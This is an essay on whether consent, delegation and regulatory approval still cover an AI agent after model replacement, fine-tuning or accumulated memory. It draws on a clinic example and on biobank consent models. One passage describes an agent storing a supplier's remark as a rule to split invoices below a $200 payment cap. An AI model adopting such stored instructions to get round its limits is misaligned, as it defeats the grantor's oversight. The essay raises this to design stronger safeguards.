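# When an AI System Changes, Does Its Authorization Still Hold?

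## What is authorized, and what changes afterwards

An authorization is a decision that lets an AI system do something it could not rightly do otherwise. For example, a patient may agree to let software read her messages, a business may let software spend its money, or a regulator may clear a product for sale. Whoever makes the decision is the grantor, and the uses, actions and changes it covers are its scope. Grantors decide about a system as it is on a particular day. Vendors and operators then keep changing it, usually under the same name, and someone has to work out whether the decision still covers the changed system.

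Suppose that in January a small clinic installs an AI assistant from an outside vendor. The manager lets it answer patients' messages, book appointments and pay suppliers up to $200 an invoice. Patients sign a form agreeing that the assistant may read what they write to the clinic. By June the vendor has replaced the underlying model with a newer one. The clinic has fine-tuned the new model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here the staff's past replies. The assistant has also built up five months of memory, such as which patients prefer a phone call and which supplier tends to send corrected invoices. Patients still see the same name on their screens. Nobody has asked them to agree again, and the manager has not reviewed the $200 limit since setting it.

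The authorized baseline is the January system and any measurements of its behavior made at the time. Judging the June system means comparing it with this baseline.

### Consent, delegation and official approval

The patients, unlike the manager, gave consent in January. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, describes the standard view that competent adults, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Without the patients' consent, software that read their messages about their health would intrude on them.

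The manager delegated some of the clinic's existing powers to the assistant, within limits. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) says a delegation must establish two separate things, whom the agent acts for and how much authority it receives. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers software agents acting inside a person's accounts, adds that the permission should be explicit, task-specific, revocable and no wider than the account holder's own rights. By that standard, permission to book appointments does not include permission to pay invoices, and the clinic must be able to cut off the assistant's access without closing its own bank account. The $200 figure is an effect ceiling, an outer limit that only the grantor can raise.

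A human bookkeeper might work under the same $200 limit, but she would also work under supervision, professional duty and the prospect of losing her job. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that organizations can give trusted employees wide discretion because of these restraints, several of which have no straightforward equivalent in software. An employee may have the access to do something and still hold back because the circumstances are odd. Organizations cannot assume that an agent will hold back too, so Shajari considers access permission alone too weak a basis for delegation.

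Official approval comes from public law. In the European Union, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show before sale that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, points out that an independent body assesses some systems, while the provider may assess others internally, so official approval does not always involve outside review. Ferrario's example, software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority, needs this approval, while an assistant that only books appointments may never need it.

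One grantor cannot decide for another. If the manager tests the June model and is satisfied with it, the clinic's delegation may be valid while the patients' consent remains in doubt, because she cannot consent for them.

### When consent is valid

Bioethicists have worked out the conditions in most detail for consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent requires that a person be competent to decide, receive the relevant information, understand it and choose freely. Research participants also have the right to withdraw at any point. The Belmont Report, the 1979 US statement of research ethics, similarly calls for people to enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. At the clinic, choosing freely means that a patient who refuses the assistant can still reach a nurse. The right to withdraw means she can later tell the clinic to keep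 the assistant out of her messages and remain a patient.

The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* takes a longer list from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Its last two items are a decision in favor of a plan and the authorization of that plan. Keeping them separate is useful here because a patient may think an AI assistant is a good idea without having authorized this clinic to run this one on her messages.

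Philosophers disagree about how much understanding the conditions require. Some hold that a person who has failed to understand hasn't authorized anything. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, think it enough that she had a fair opportunity to understand and that nobody deceived her. There is a similar dispute over whether the clinic has to tell her what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would. Professionals don't customarily mention that a vendor replaces its model every few months, though a reasonable patient might well want to know.

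People can validly consent without knowing everything that will happen afterwards. Bioethicists generally accept that a trial participant can give informed consent even though not all the side effects are known yet. By the same reasoning, the patients could validly consent in January although nobody knew what the June model would be like. It is still uncertain what their consent covered.

That uncertainty comes from the structure of consent. A person consents to someone's doing something "under a certain description", in the encyclopedia's phrase. In its example, a man agrees that a physician may touch him as part of a cancer examination; the same touch for another purpose would fall outside what he agreed to. Descriptions can also be wide, as in the broad consent that US federal rules have allowed since 2018, which lets people who give blood in one trial agree to its use in any future trial.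 The clinic's patients agreed to something like "the clinic's AI assistant reading my messages", which describes the January system and the June system equally well.

### What the system consists of, and how it changes

The assistant consists of several parts. The model is the trained network that produces the text and chooses the next step. It works with written instructions, a memory, and tools such as the appointment calendar and the payment account. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, call the parts around the model the harness. They argue that a user authorizes the model and harness together, since the harness helps determine which actions the model can take and how it takes them. There are also safeguards, such as a payment gateway that rejects any invoice above $200 whatever the model requests. Zhang and Zhang consider safeguards part of the setting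 where the agent acts, not part of the agent itself, but the manager still relied on the gateway when authorizing the assistant.

They also separate three easily confused properties. Competence is what the agent can work out, affordance is what its tools make possible, and authority is what the surrounding system permits. A cleverer model in June may make the assistant competent to negotiate a discount with a supplier, but that doesn't give it the authority to sign the new contract.

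The system's parts change in different ways, and each change leaves something visible the same. Replacement, fine-tuning and accumulated memory have already happened at the clinic, and the other rows show changes that could follow.

| Change | At the clinic | What looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of the model | The vendor retires the January model and runs a newer one | Name, instructions, tools, memory |
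| Fine-tuning | The clinic trains the model on past staff replies | Vendor, tools, instructions |
| New tools or instructions | The clinic connects the assistant to laboratory results | The model |
| Accumulated memory | The assistant stores notes and reuses them in later tasks | Model, tools, written instructions |
| New surroundings | An outbreak brings messages from much sicker patients | The entire system |

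Updates are changes that somebody decides to make, such as replacing a model, fine-tuning it or adding a tool. Memory accumulates without anyone deciding that it should, and it can cause behavioral drift, a change in what the system does that nobody chose.

Reloading the same instructions and memory into a new model may not preserve a system's behavior, though operators often assume that doing so makes the replacement harmless. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving three openly available models (GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek) the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of refusing to cut corners. Each model then faced workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields and had to hold to its decision when challenged. Across 5,760 runs, including control runs without the description and memories,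 replacing GLM with Gemma shifted the rate of rule-following by 3.3 percentage points, and replacing Gemma with DeepSeek shifted it by 2.5. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek made no detectable difference. The description and memories raised Gemma's rate by 5.8 points and had no measurable effect on the other two models.

These shifts are small, all the models followed the rules more than 90% of the time, and the 2.5-point result is barely statistically significant. The finding about the reloaded files matters more for the clinic. The same instructions and memories had a real effect on one model and almost none on another, so the clinic cannot infer from unchanged files that the June assistant will handle a pushy supplier as the January one did.

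Memory deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that stores unchecked tool output as a rule for later use. A remark that informs a single answer may not matter, but once the agent keeps it and applies it to later tasks, it works as an instruction that no one wrote or reviewed. If the clinic's assistant stores a supplier's line that "orders over $200 should come as two invoices", the manager's limit is still in force, but larger orders can get past it because each invoice falls below the limit.

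An authorization can also become outdated when the system has not changed. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owner has tested and approved for ordinary market conditions. If a severe disruption hits the market, the model, strategy, tools and credentials stay the same, but the evidence that justified letting the agent trade alone came from calmer markets. The owner may then have reason to cut the agent's limits or require human approval for each trade. Zhang and Zhang make a similar point about stages of work. A coding agent that moves from testing a program to releasing it can do much more lasting damage, even though none of its parts have changed.

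### Who or what holds the authorization

When the manager said in January that "the assistant" could pay invoices, she may have meant any of three things. Whether her authorization still holds after the vendor replaces the model depends on which one she meant.

She may have been relying on a company. On this view, the authorization belongs to whoever answers for the system, much as a customer who hires a cleaning firm accepts whichever cleaner the firm sends. The authorization survives a change of model as long as the same company still answers for the result and keeps to the agreed limits. A sale of the vendor to a competitor could end it even if the software stayed the same. This view requires an identifiable company, which can be hard to find. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts, who observed that one workflow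 may combine a model, a software framework, plug-ins and user data from different parties. It is then hard to establish who controlled a given decision. In June, the vendor supplies the clinic's model, the clinic has retrained it, and a third firm may run the payment service.

Or she may have been relying on the particular model version that she tried out. Her evidence was about that version's behavior, so her permission covers only that version. Replacing the model ends the authorization, and the June assistant needs a fresh decision, called re-authorization. Fine-tuning would plausibly have the same effect, because it alters the model itself. The results of Kang and colleagues give this view some support, since changing the model altered the agent's conduct in two of their three pairings. In the third, the agent behaved much as before, which fits the view less well.

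The remaining candidate is the whole working system: model, instructions, tools, memory and safeguards as they operate together. Replacing the model then changes one component, and the consequences depend on how important that component is. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, give it little importance. They conclude that an agent whose model has been swapped has migrated rather than died, provided that its identity record, memory and code continue under an authorized line of succession. In their trials an agent kept its memory and task records when it moved from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, though they note that this continuity does not establish equal behavior. Zhang and Zhang give the model more importance. Under their approach a replacement requires new measurements, and the authorization continues only if this kind of change falls within its transition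 envelope, the set of changes that the grantor stated in advance would not end it.

### Why scope can be settled before identity

All three views bear on whether the June assistant is the same system as the January one. Philosophers don't agree on the answer, even for the simpler case of a chatbot in a single conversation. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss several candidates for what a user is talking to, among them the model, the model as it runs in one conversation, and the "thread" that passes from one model to the next when a service switches between them. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the thread, which survives a change of model, but Beckmann and Butlin prefer the running model, which does not. In *This Is So Claude!*, however, Loi (2026) observes that people successfully refer to "Claude", and recognize its manner in an unfamiliar text, without knowing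 what would make it one continuing thing.

Whether a change is within scope is a separate question from whether the system is still the same one. Shajari's trading agent is the same system by any standard, but the crash still took it outside the conditions for which its owner had approved it. If the patients' form had said that the vendor would replace the model each spring, and the patients had understood this, a June replacement could be within scope even if everyone agreed that the result was a new system. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes the corresponding point about software: an operator can install identical code twice without giving both copies the same authority, while a program that engineers have rebuilt may be the successor that the grantor intended. Deciding whether a change is within scope means comparing it with what the grantor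 agreed to, which requires a record of the agreement and some facts about the change.

Ferrario takes the opposing position, at least for EU law. He argues that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems already depend on judgments about whether an updated system is still the same one, and that regulators should make those judgments openly. He imagines a hospital using triage software during an outbreak of respiratory disease. The provider retrains the software every night for about a month and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The software remains as accurate as before, but its explanations for different patients become too similar to be useful. The provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is substantially different and want a full reassessment. The Act gives Ferrario some support, since under Recital 128 a system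 should count as new and undergo a new assessment after a change that may affect its compliance or that alters its intended purpose.

Yet the order of reasoning in that recital favors keeping the questions separate. An assessor first determines whether the change affects compliance or purpose, and the label "new system" follows from that finding. The Act's definition of a substantial modification, the kind of change that triggers reassessment, also depends on whether the provider had planned the change in the initial assessment, which is a question about scope. Ferrario's own criterion for sameness, from *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), is similarly based on what the system is for and how well it keeps to its requirements, not on its parts. The provider and the clinicians could have their whole dispute, beginning with the explanations, without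 using the word "same".

Sameness still has one practical use, which is helping to decide whether a finding about one system applies to another. Ferrario's provider has licensed the triage software to twelve institutions, and when one finds a fault, the other eleven need to know whether their copies have it too. The clinic faces a similar question when the vendor offers test results for a model that the clinic has since fine-tuned. How far those results apply to the fine-tuned model depends on how similar the two models are in the respects the tests measured.

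An authorization can also be worded so that the system's identity matters. If the manager had approved "the January model and no other", the clinic would have to check which model is running. It could do so from the vendor's version records, without a theory of what makes an AI system the same thing over time. The patients' form has no such clause. It refers to the clinic's AI assistant but doesn't mention replacement, fine-tuning or memory, so whether it covers the system in use in June depends on how the patients could reasonably have understood the few words the clinic chose.

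## Choosing how much future change to cover: broad, tiered and dynamic consent

In its January form, the clinic could have told patients that the vendor would replace the model from time to time, promised to ask them before each change, or let them accept some changes and refuse others. Biobanks, which store human samples and health data for later research, have faced this choice since the 1990s, and bioethicists still disagree about it. Anyone authorizing a system that will change can draw on the options they have debated, although some of the reasons behind those options do not hold for an AI agent.

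### Why biobanks met the problem first

Medical researchers traditionally asked for consent to one study at a time, so they could tell participants who was running it, what they hoped to find and what the risks were. Someone joining a study of treadmill exercise, for example, could learn how likely she was to pull a muscle. *The Biobank Consent Debate* explains that valid consent requires this information, but that a biobank cannot give donors all of it because nobody yet knows who will use their samples or for what.

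*Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) describes the problems with asking donors to consent to each new project. A biobank may supply the same samples to dozens or hundreds of new projects a year and keep them for decades, and donors enroll before anyone has thought of most of the research. Asking every donor about every project takes money and staff time away from research. Donors who never reply can skew the results, because they may differ from those who do. People who get repeated requests tend to stop answering or to agree without reading.

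The risks differ too. Once a nurse has drawn the blood, the donor faces almost no physical danger. But she can still be harmed if her genetic data leak, or if someone uses her sample for research she finds objectionable. Mikkelsen and colleagues argue that the danger of a leak depends mostly on how the biobank stores and shares data, whichever study is under way. She would therefore learn little about the main risk she is taking from a consent form about a single study.

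### Six ways to ask

Bioethicists have proposed several models of consent, which differ mainly in who decides about a study that nobody had planned when the donor enrolled.

| Model | What the donor settles at enrollment | Who decides about a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Study-specific | One study | The donor, every time |
| Blanket | Any use at all | The biobank |
| Broad | A described range of research | An ethics committee, within that range |
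| Tiered | Yes or no to each listed category | The biobank, by matching the study to a category |
| Dynamic | A first set of choices, which she can change online | The donor, unless she has chosen to leave it to others |
| Meta | How she wants the biobank to ask about each category | The donor or a committee, as she chose |

Blanket consent sets no limits on the research. Broad consent describes a range of research, and a committee checks each new project against it. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably, but Dutch ethics boards generally reject blanket consent, according to *Governing the research-care divide in clinical biobanking*. The boards want the form to name a research area, and they want continuing oversight of how researchers use the samples. A donor who gives broad consent learns at enrollment what the biobank is for and who oversees it. After that she may hear nothing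 for years, unless a researcher proposes something outside the agreed range. She can withdraw at any time.

Tiered consent gives her a list of research uses to accept or refuse. The list typically separates kinds of disease, public from private research, or identifiable from anonymous use, so she might accept cancer research but refuse anything commercial. Meta consent also lets her choose how she is asked for each kind of research. She could give a single broad consent to publicly funded health research, for example, but require a separate request for every study with possible military uses. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, showed that a smartphone app can collect such preferences from Danish adults. A biobank would then have to apply these preferences for decades, including to kinds of research that didn't exist when the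 donor chose them.

*Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a system in which a biobank donor has a personal account that she can open on a computer or tablet to see how researchers are using her sample, change her earlier choices and set how often the biobank contacts her. The software attaches her choices to her data in a form that other computers can read, so a laboratory abroad receives her conditions along with the data. She can ask to decide on each study, or give broad consent and switch off the messages.

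That flexibility has made the term ambiguous. *Dynamic consent* (Bruns and Winkler, 2024) separates the software from the stricter idea that researchers should ask each donor about each new study. CHRIS, a health study that began in a rural district of northern Italy in 2011, more or less adopted the software without the stricter idea. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study's 13,393 participants consented to research in broad areas such as heart disease and cancer. Some terms, including storage in the biobank, are conditions of taking part. Participants can change other choices online or by phone at any time, including whether the study may share their data with outside partners and what should happen to their samples after they die.

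### The argument over dynamic consent

Kaye and colleagues observe that people keep making choices throughout their lives, while a paper form records only what they thought on the day they signed. They also point to two practical problems with broad consent. Withdrawal is often all or nothing, so a donor who objects to a single project must either accept it or leave the biobank. And when researchers propose something outside the original consent but have no practical way to contact donors, an ethics committee has to decide on their behalf. If the biobank could easily contact donors, it could ask them directly.

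Three Norwegian ethicists, Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg, had already defended broad consent against such arguments in 2013. Pär Segerdahl, writing on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog (2013), highlights two of their objections to dynamic consent. The first is that it encourages the therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a research project exists to treat its participants. The second is that it splits the ethical review of public health research into private decisions, when a committee could weigh the interests of everyone affected. Segerdahl adds that hundreds of thousands of people would have to keep track, for the rest of their lives, of planned research on samples they gave decades ago, while researchers were free to come and go. He still wants biobanks to publish what they are doing, so that people who object can withdraw.

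Kaye and colleagues answer the concern about workload by pointing out that a donor can use the same software to give broad consent and ask for no updates. This resolves the concern, but Bruns and Winkler note that Kaye and colleagues also consider broad consent inadequate as informed consent. If that were true, a biobank could not accept broad consent even from a donor who wanted to give it, and she would have to decide study by study. Defenders of dynamic consent therefore cannot both offer broad consent as an option and dismiss it as uninformed.

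Bruns and Winkler also distinguish informing donors from asking for their consent. A biobank can inform donors about every study under a single broad consent, and anyone who dislikes a study can then withdraw. More information does not always improve understanding, however. Clinical trial participants often cannot repeat what researchers told them beforehand about the aims and risks.

Bruns and Winkler also dispute the claim that more decisions give donors more control worth having. They imagine a donor, Melvin, who lets study A use his genetic data but rejects study B. He may have pressed the wrong button, decided on a whim, or rejected study B because a woman leads it. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they argue that respect for autonomy protects considered choices, and they deny that anyone has a duty to keep Melvin's data away from female researchers.

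Melvin's case only partly supports their argument. Under the broad consent they prefer, he could withdraw completely for the same bad reason, and the biobank would have to let him go. If his motives don't count against a complete refusal, it is hard to see why they should count against a partial one. The example does support the more modest conclusion that a biobank need not design menus that invite people to choose on trivial or prejudiced grounds. Similarly, the clinic's patients should not have to justify a refusal, but the clinic need not offer them a separate choice about every setting in the software.

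### Making broad consent deeper

Mikkelsen and colleagues favor broad consent, though not as biobanks usually practice it. They judge each consent model by whether it informs donors about the relevant risks, lets them compare the research with their own values, and protects them for as long as they take part, including by giving them a real chance to reconsider.

They criticize dynamic consent because a donor deciding at home may have a relative looking over her shoulder, and no professional is there to notice that she is confused or under pressure. With tiered consent, the form records which categories a donor chose but not the assumptions behind her choice. Suppose she agrees to cancer research, assuming that it will not involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes an important technique in some cancer research, and the biobank's staff hand over her sample because she ticked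 "cancer research". Meta consent also relies on categories, so it has the same weakness. Some categories are also hard to apply. For example, a donor may want to support only public research, but much of the research at public institutions now has private partners.

Broad consent is better at informing people about risk. The biobank already knows its rules for storage and sharing when donors enroll, and because it asks for consent only once, it can make time for a proper face-to-face conversation. But broad consent gives donors little protection against research that offends their values, and a donor who has heard nothing for ten years may have forgotten that they are enrolled and can withdraw.

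Mikkelsen and colleagues would add two things to make broad consent "deep". The biobank would keep donors informed throughout, and before each new study, reviewers would have to ask whether it falls within what the donors agreed to. This question would be separate from the usual ethical review, because a study can be safe, well designed and valuable and still fall outside the consent. The clinic should also keep the questions separate, because evidence from the vendor that the June model makes fewer mistakes doesn't show that patients agreed to it.

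It is less clear that deep broad consent solves the cloning case. A reviewer reading a broad form has no better record of what the donor took for granted than an administrator reading ticked boxes. The reviewer can do better only if the original form states the biobank's limits, and a tiered form could state them too. Under either model, much of the protection comes from careful drafting and a conscientious reviewer.

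Consent with no end date can also expose more information as time passes. US research rules allow broad consent to run indefinitely, and UK Biobank, a large British health study, asks participants for access to their medical records even after they die. A patient at the clinic might sign the form when she is writing only about a sprained ankle. Two years later she may be writing about depression or a pregnancy her family doesn't know about, and her right to withdraw won't help her if she has forgotten that she signed.

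Critics of open-ended consent propose a time limit, for example five years, on access to new records, after which the biobank would have to ask for consent again. It could keep the records it already held, even if it lost touch with the donor. Some donors would decline to renew, and long-term studies would lose those donors' later data. The critics accept this loss because participants have always had the right to leave.

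### What biobanks do and what donors want

Biobank practice has mostly followed the broad model. In *Data in question*, Goisauf, Martin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 273 people in 32 countries who manage or work with biobanks, between December 2017 and March 2018. Of those who described their current consent terms, 59.7% said the biobank could use samples for multiple projects without asking donors again. Another 24.2% said samples could serve only the study the donor had agreed to, and 9.5% said donors could choose. A much larger share of respondents, 33.3%, thought donors should be able to choose, although 50.5% favored reuse without asking again.

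Much of this broad consent appears to give donors little information or involvement. Only 34.0% of respondents said that their consent process gave donors details of the research under way, for instance through an online tool. When Goisauf and colleagues asked what kept respondents from involving donors more, 59.5% cited a lack of money and 51.0% a lack of time, while 17.5% admitted to a lack of interest. These are professionals' own accounts of their work, and nearly a third of the people who started the survey did not finish it.

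People disagree about how often biobanks should ask for consent. In *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, 39.0% of 5,086 respondents wanted to be asked about each new project, 17.7% wanted to be asked only once, and 29.4% said it would depend on the project. In *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking*, by contrast, 59.6% of the 89 patients who answered preferred to consent once and 10.1% wanted to be asked every time. Patients may be keener than the general public to see research go ahead, but the patient survey is small and the two surveys offered different options, so the difference may not mean much.

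Individual preferences also shift. When 45 of the cancer patients answered a second time, 20 responses changed, though the overall split hardly moved. A larger survey, completed by 1,164 participants in a DNA biobank, asked again whether relatives could have access to their samples after their death. Forty percent gave a different answer than they had at enrollment. Of these, 94% had first restricted access and had since become comfortable with allowing more.

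The researchers took this as support for dynamic consent, and it does show that an old form can misstate what people now want. But here the old forms erred mostly on the side of caution, and the question was about relatives, not research.

Donors may not go to a website to record such changes. In CHRIS, few participants changed their choices during the recruitment years, although they said they valued being able to. They may have been content with their choices, but the results from the DNA biobank suggest another explanation: people revise their answers when someone asks and rarely think to do so otherwise. If so, an unchanged setting is weak evidence that the person still agrees.

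### How an AI agent differs from a stored sample

The clinic resembles a biobank in several ways. In January, neither the manager nor the vendor could have described the June model in any detail. Patients would soon tire of being asked to consent to every update, and many would forget what they had signed. But the clinic also differs from a biobank in ways that affect which model of consent will work.

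The best argument for broad consent comes from Mikkelsen and colleagues, who reason that the main risk to a donor comes from the biobank's own rules, which apply to every study, so the donor can judge it once. A clinic can say something similar about storing patients' messages. If the vendor keeps them on the same servers under the same access rules, replacing the model may barely alter the risk of a leak. The argument is weaker for an AI agent's actions because, unlike a stored sample, an agent acts in somebody's name. When the clinic's assistant pays a supplier, the clinic has made that payment.

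The risk of a wrong payment, or of a reply that overlooks a warning sign, depends on how the current model behaves. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the manager cannot assess that risk once for all future models. The $200 ceiling at least limits the loss from any single payment, whichever model makes it, but she has no comparable limit on the harm from a mistaken reply about chest pain.

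Biobank consent also relies on somebody proposing each study. A researcher describes the work in an application, and a committee or a donor can respond before it begins. An update can be handled the same way if the vendor announces it early enough. But nobody proposes behavioral drift, so when the assistant turns a supplier's remark into a rule for splitting invoices, there is no application to review and nothing to post on a patient's consent page. The clinic has to measure the assistant's behavior at intervals and treat a large enough change as if someone had proposed it.

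Broad consent also relies on a reviewer with no stake in the decision. *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, a paper on a community in Nigeria, describes approval by an ethics board as an increasingly common part of biobank governance. A software vendor may have no equivalent, so the person who decides whether an update still counts as "the clinic's AI assistant" may be the product manager who wants to release it. Broad consent then effectively becomes blanket consent.

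The clinic's manager is not fully independent either, since the assistant saves her staff time. She could ask an outside clinician or a patients' representative to review updates, or share a reviewer with neighboring clinics. The reviewer would need the vendor's description of each change and the power to delay the update. That power may be hard to get from a vendor that updates all its customers on the same day.

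Withdrawal is also harder for a patient than for a donor. A donor who leaves a biobank gives up little, because the biobank was not treating her. Bruns and Winkler would even let researchers use health data unless people opt out, which they consider fair because anyone who objects can refuse. That reasoning depends on people being able to refuse without losing much. A patient who refuses the assistant may wait longer for an answer, and if the clinic has closed its phone line, she may have no practical way to book an appointment. So her continued use of the assistant is poor evidence that she agrees to it.

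The manager is in a similar position with the vendor. Once the vendor retires the January model, she cannot refuse the June one and keep using the old one. An authorization that relies on a right to withdraw therefore has to guarantee a fallback, such as a staffed phone line for patients and a period when the manager can still run the old model. Fine-tuning needs particular care because deleting a patient's correspondence from the clinic's files does not remove what the model has learned from it.

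The clinic can put a question to its patients more easily than a biobank can, because it already exchanges messages with them and doesn't have to trace people who enrolled decades ago. But it should not have the assistant ask the question. Mikkelsen and colleagues worry about relatives influencing a donor's decision at home. An assistant that asks a patient to approve its own replacement while she is trying to get an appointment could also put her under pressure.

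### Which model suits which authorization

Broad consent is a sensible default for reading patients' messages, provided patients are told in enough detail what they are agreeing to. On the consent form, the clinic should explain what the assistant is for, warn that the vendor will replace the model, promise notice of each replacement, name the outside reviewer and set an end date, perhaps two years away. The June model would then need no fresh consent, as long as the reviewer found that it did the same job under the same rules for storing and sharing messages. Patients who disliked the change could move to the phone line.

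A use belongs in its own tier if a reasonable patient might want to accept or refuse it separately. Fine-tuning is the clearest case, since a patient may be happy for the assistant to read her messages but not for the clinic to train a model on its correspondence with her. Access to laboratory results is another example. Tiers work best when they describe what the assistant does with a patient's information, which the clinic can check. A distinction between "minor updates" and "major updates" would be as unclear as the one between public and private research, and the vendor would decide which updates counted as minor.

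The clinic should also write down the assumptions behind each tier, to avoid repeating the cloning case. A patient may agree to let the assistant book appointments on the assumption that a nurse decides who is urgent. If the June model starts ranking patients by urgency, it will still be booking appointments, so the reviewer will see that it has gone beyond what the patient accepted only if that assumption is written down.

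The manager's delegation calls for something closer to study-specific consent. The clinic has only one manager to ask, and the vendor replaces the model every few months, so she can examine each replacement before it handles any payments. This avoids the usual objection to study-specific consent, which is the burden of repeatedly contacting huge numbers of donors. For smaller changes, such as a reworded instruction, a broad approval under the $200 ceiling should be enough. If she had to approve every one, she would soon be agreeing without reading, as weary donors do.

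Consent is harder to arrange when a company has a million customers who each let an agent spend their money. As with the clinic's manager, the risk depends on the current model, but the company cannot expect a million people to examine every replacement. A workable compromise is for customers to give broad consent to replacements under a low spending ceiling, with an independent reviewer. Any customer who wants a higher ceiling would make a separate decision. For official approval, regulators can use a similar arrangement called a change plan, approving in advance a list of future changes and the tests each must pass.

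Dynamic consent software is useful under any of these arrangements because it can deliver notices, record past choices and let people withdraw from one use without leaving altogether. The clinic should still ask patients directly whether they want to renew their consent when the end date arrives, and not count unchanged settings as renewal.

A few patients will want to decide on every replacement of the model, and meta consent would let them say so. The clinic should offer that option only if staff can handle a patient's messages without the assistant while she decides.

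If the clinic cannot find an independent reviewer, it should ask patients for narrower consent. The form could cover only the current model, or expire after six months, so that patients themselves decide sooner about later changes. A blanket form letting the clinic use AI on patients' messages as it sees fit would avoid repeat requests, but a patient who objected to the June model could not cite any limit in the form.

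## Writing an authorization whose limits can be checked

A reviewer of changes under a broad authorization needs limits she can check against facts about the system. The clinic's form refers only to "the clinic's AI assistant", which gives her little to check. A more useful document would identify the approved system, limit what it may do, list the changes allowed and state the test results it must still achieve after those changes.

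### Choosing what to tie the authorization to

The clinic tied its form to a product name. It could instead have tied it to an exact copy of the system, a list of its tools, a single working session or a single action. Zhang and Zhang compare these four options, but not the product name. Each of the four misses some changes that matter and hinders harmless activity.

| Authorization tied to | Changes it misses | What it blocks needlessly |
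|---|---|---|
| Product name | Anything that leaves the name alone, including a new model | The same system after a rebranding |
| Exact fingerprint of the system | Changes in the surroundings, such as sicker patients | The system after a corrected typing error or one new note in memory |
| List of tools | New models, instructions and memories; a tool that works differently under its old name | The system after a routine update to one tool |
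| One session | Anything that changes before the session ends | Carrying on the next day with nothing changed |
| One action | Effects that the request for approval does not reveal | Every routine action, until someone approves it |

Patients can easily recognize a product name, but the vendor controls it. If an authorization is tied to the name, the vendor could put that name on a completely different system without ending the authorization, or end it by renaming an unchanged system.

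A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the system's files. Changing a single character in those files produces a different code, so the clinic can detect any change. But the assistant writes a note to memory whenever a patient says she would prefer a phone call. If the fingerprint covered memory too, the authorization could lapse several times a day.

A list of tools avoids that problem by leaving out memory, but it also leaves out the model. It is an imperfect guide even to the tools themselves. Zhang and Zhang point out that a tool can keep its name while the remote service behind it changes, and that a new version may have exactly the same powers as the old one.

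Permission for a whole session is convenient, but a long-running agent can pick up new tools and stored instructions before the session ends. Approving each action gives the manager the most control, because she decides about the system as it is at the time. This works only if she reads what she approves. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, recalls building software for a consumer technology company that blocked users until they accepted the latest version of its terms. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. That is one company's experience with legal documents, but a busy manager might read approval requests no more carefully.

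The clinic could combine these approaches. It could require individual approval for each payment to a new supplier and, for everything else, use a fingerprint of the model, instructions and tools to detect changes. When the fingerprint changed, the manager would check the authorization to see whether the change mattered.

### A fingerprint that prompts a new decision

Kadaboina proposes a similar alarm for agents that use other companies' services. Such an agent accepts a service's terms on behalf of the person it works for. The service would record which version of the terms the agent accepted, how the agent understood each clause, and the agent's fingerprint at the time.

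The fingerprint is there because a replacement agent may interpret the same clause differently. In Kadaboina's example, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o accepts a ban on aggregating data. If a fine-tuned model later takes over and applies a different definition of aggregation, the service can no longer rely on the old acceptance.

The fingerprint combines the model's identifier, the list of tools and the settings that affect the agent's reasoning, such as its standing instructions. Three events then require fresh consent:

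- **The service publishes new terms.** The agent compares them with the old ones and decides again.
- **The agent's fingerprint changes.** The agent reconsiders its reading of every clause.
- **The agent starts working for someone else.** The new person or organization needs an entirely new consent.

At the clinic, the corresponding events would be a payment company revising its terms, the vendor replacing the model, and another practice buying the clinic. A service can also decide how strict to be. Kadaboina suggests a financial service might ask for consent again after a change on either side, while a low-stakes service might ask only when its own terms change.

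Kadaboina tested the rules with a program that works through every possible sequence of events up to a fixed limit, which included three revisions of the terms and two changes of fingerprint. No agent in those sequences used the service after its fingerprint changed until it had consented again. The test assumed that fingerprints were truthful, but in practice each agent reports its own, and the service cannot verify it.

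The fingerprint would also miss some of the changes that concern the clinic. It does not include stored memory, so it would stay the same if the assistant adopted a supplier's rule about splitting invoices. The model's identifier is only a label, which a vendor can leave unchanged when it alters the model. But any change to the fingerprint ends the consent, so rewording a greeting would end it just as replacing the model would. Kadaboina acknowledges this and suggests that a later version could distinguish material changes from immaterial ones. The manager has to make that distinction in her own document.

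### A ceiling and a list of permitted changes

Zhang and Zhang's model separates the question of whether the authorization survives a change from the question of how much power the system should have afterwards. The person giving the authorization decides three things at the start.

One limit is the effect ceiling, *B*, a set of permitted effects, each defined by its type and what it affects. For example, *B* could include "pay a listed supplier up to $200 from the clinic's account" and "change an entry in the appointment calendar". Only a new authorization from the manager can add to *B*.

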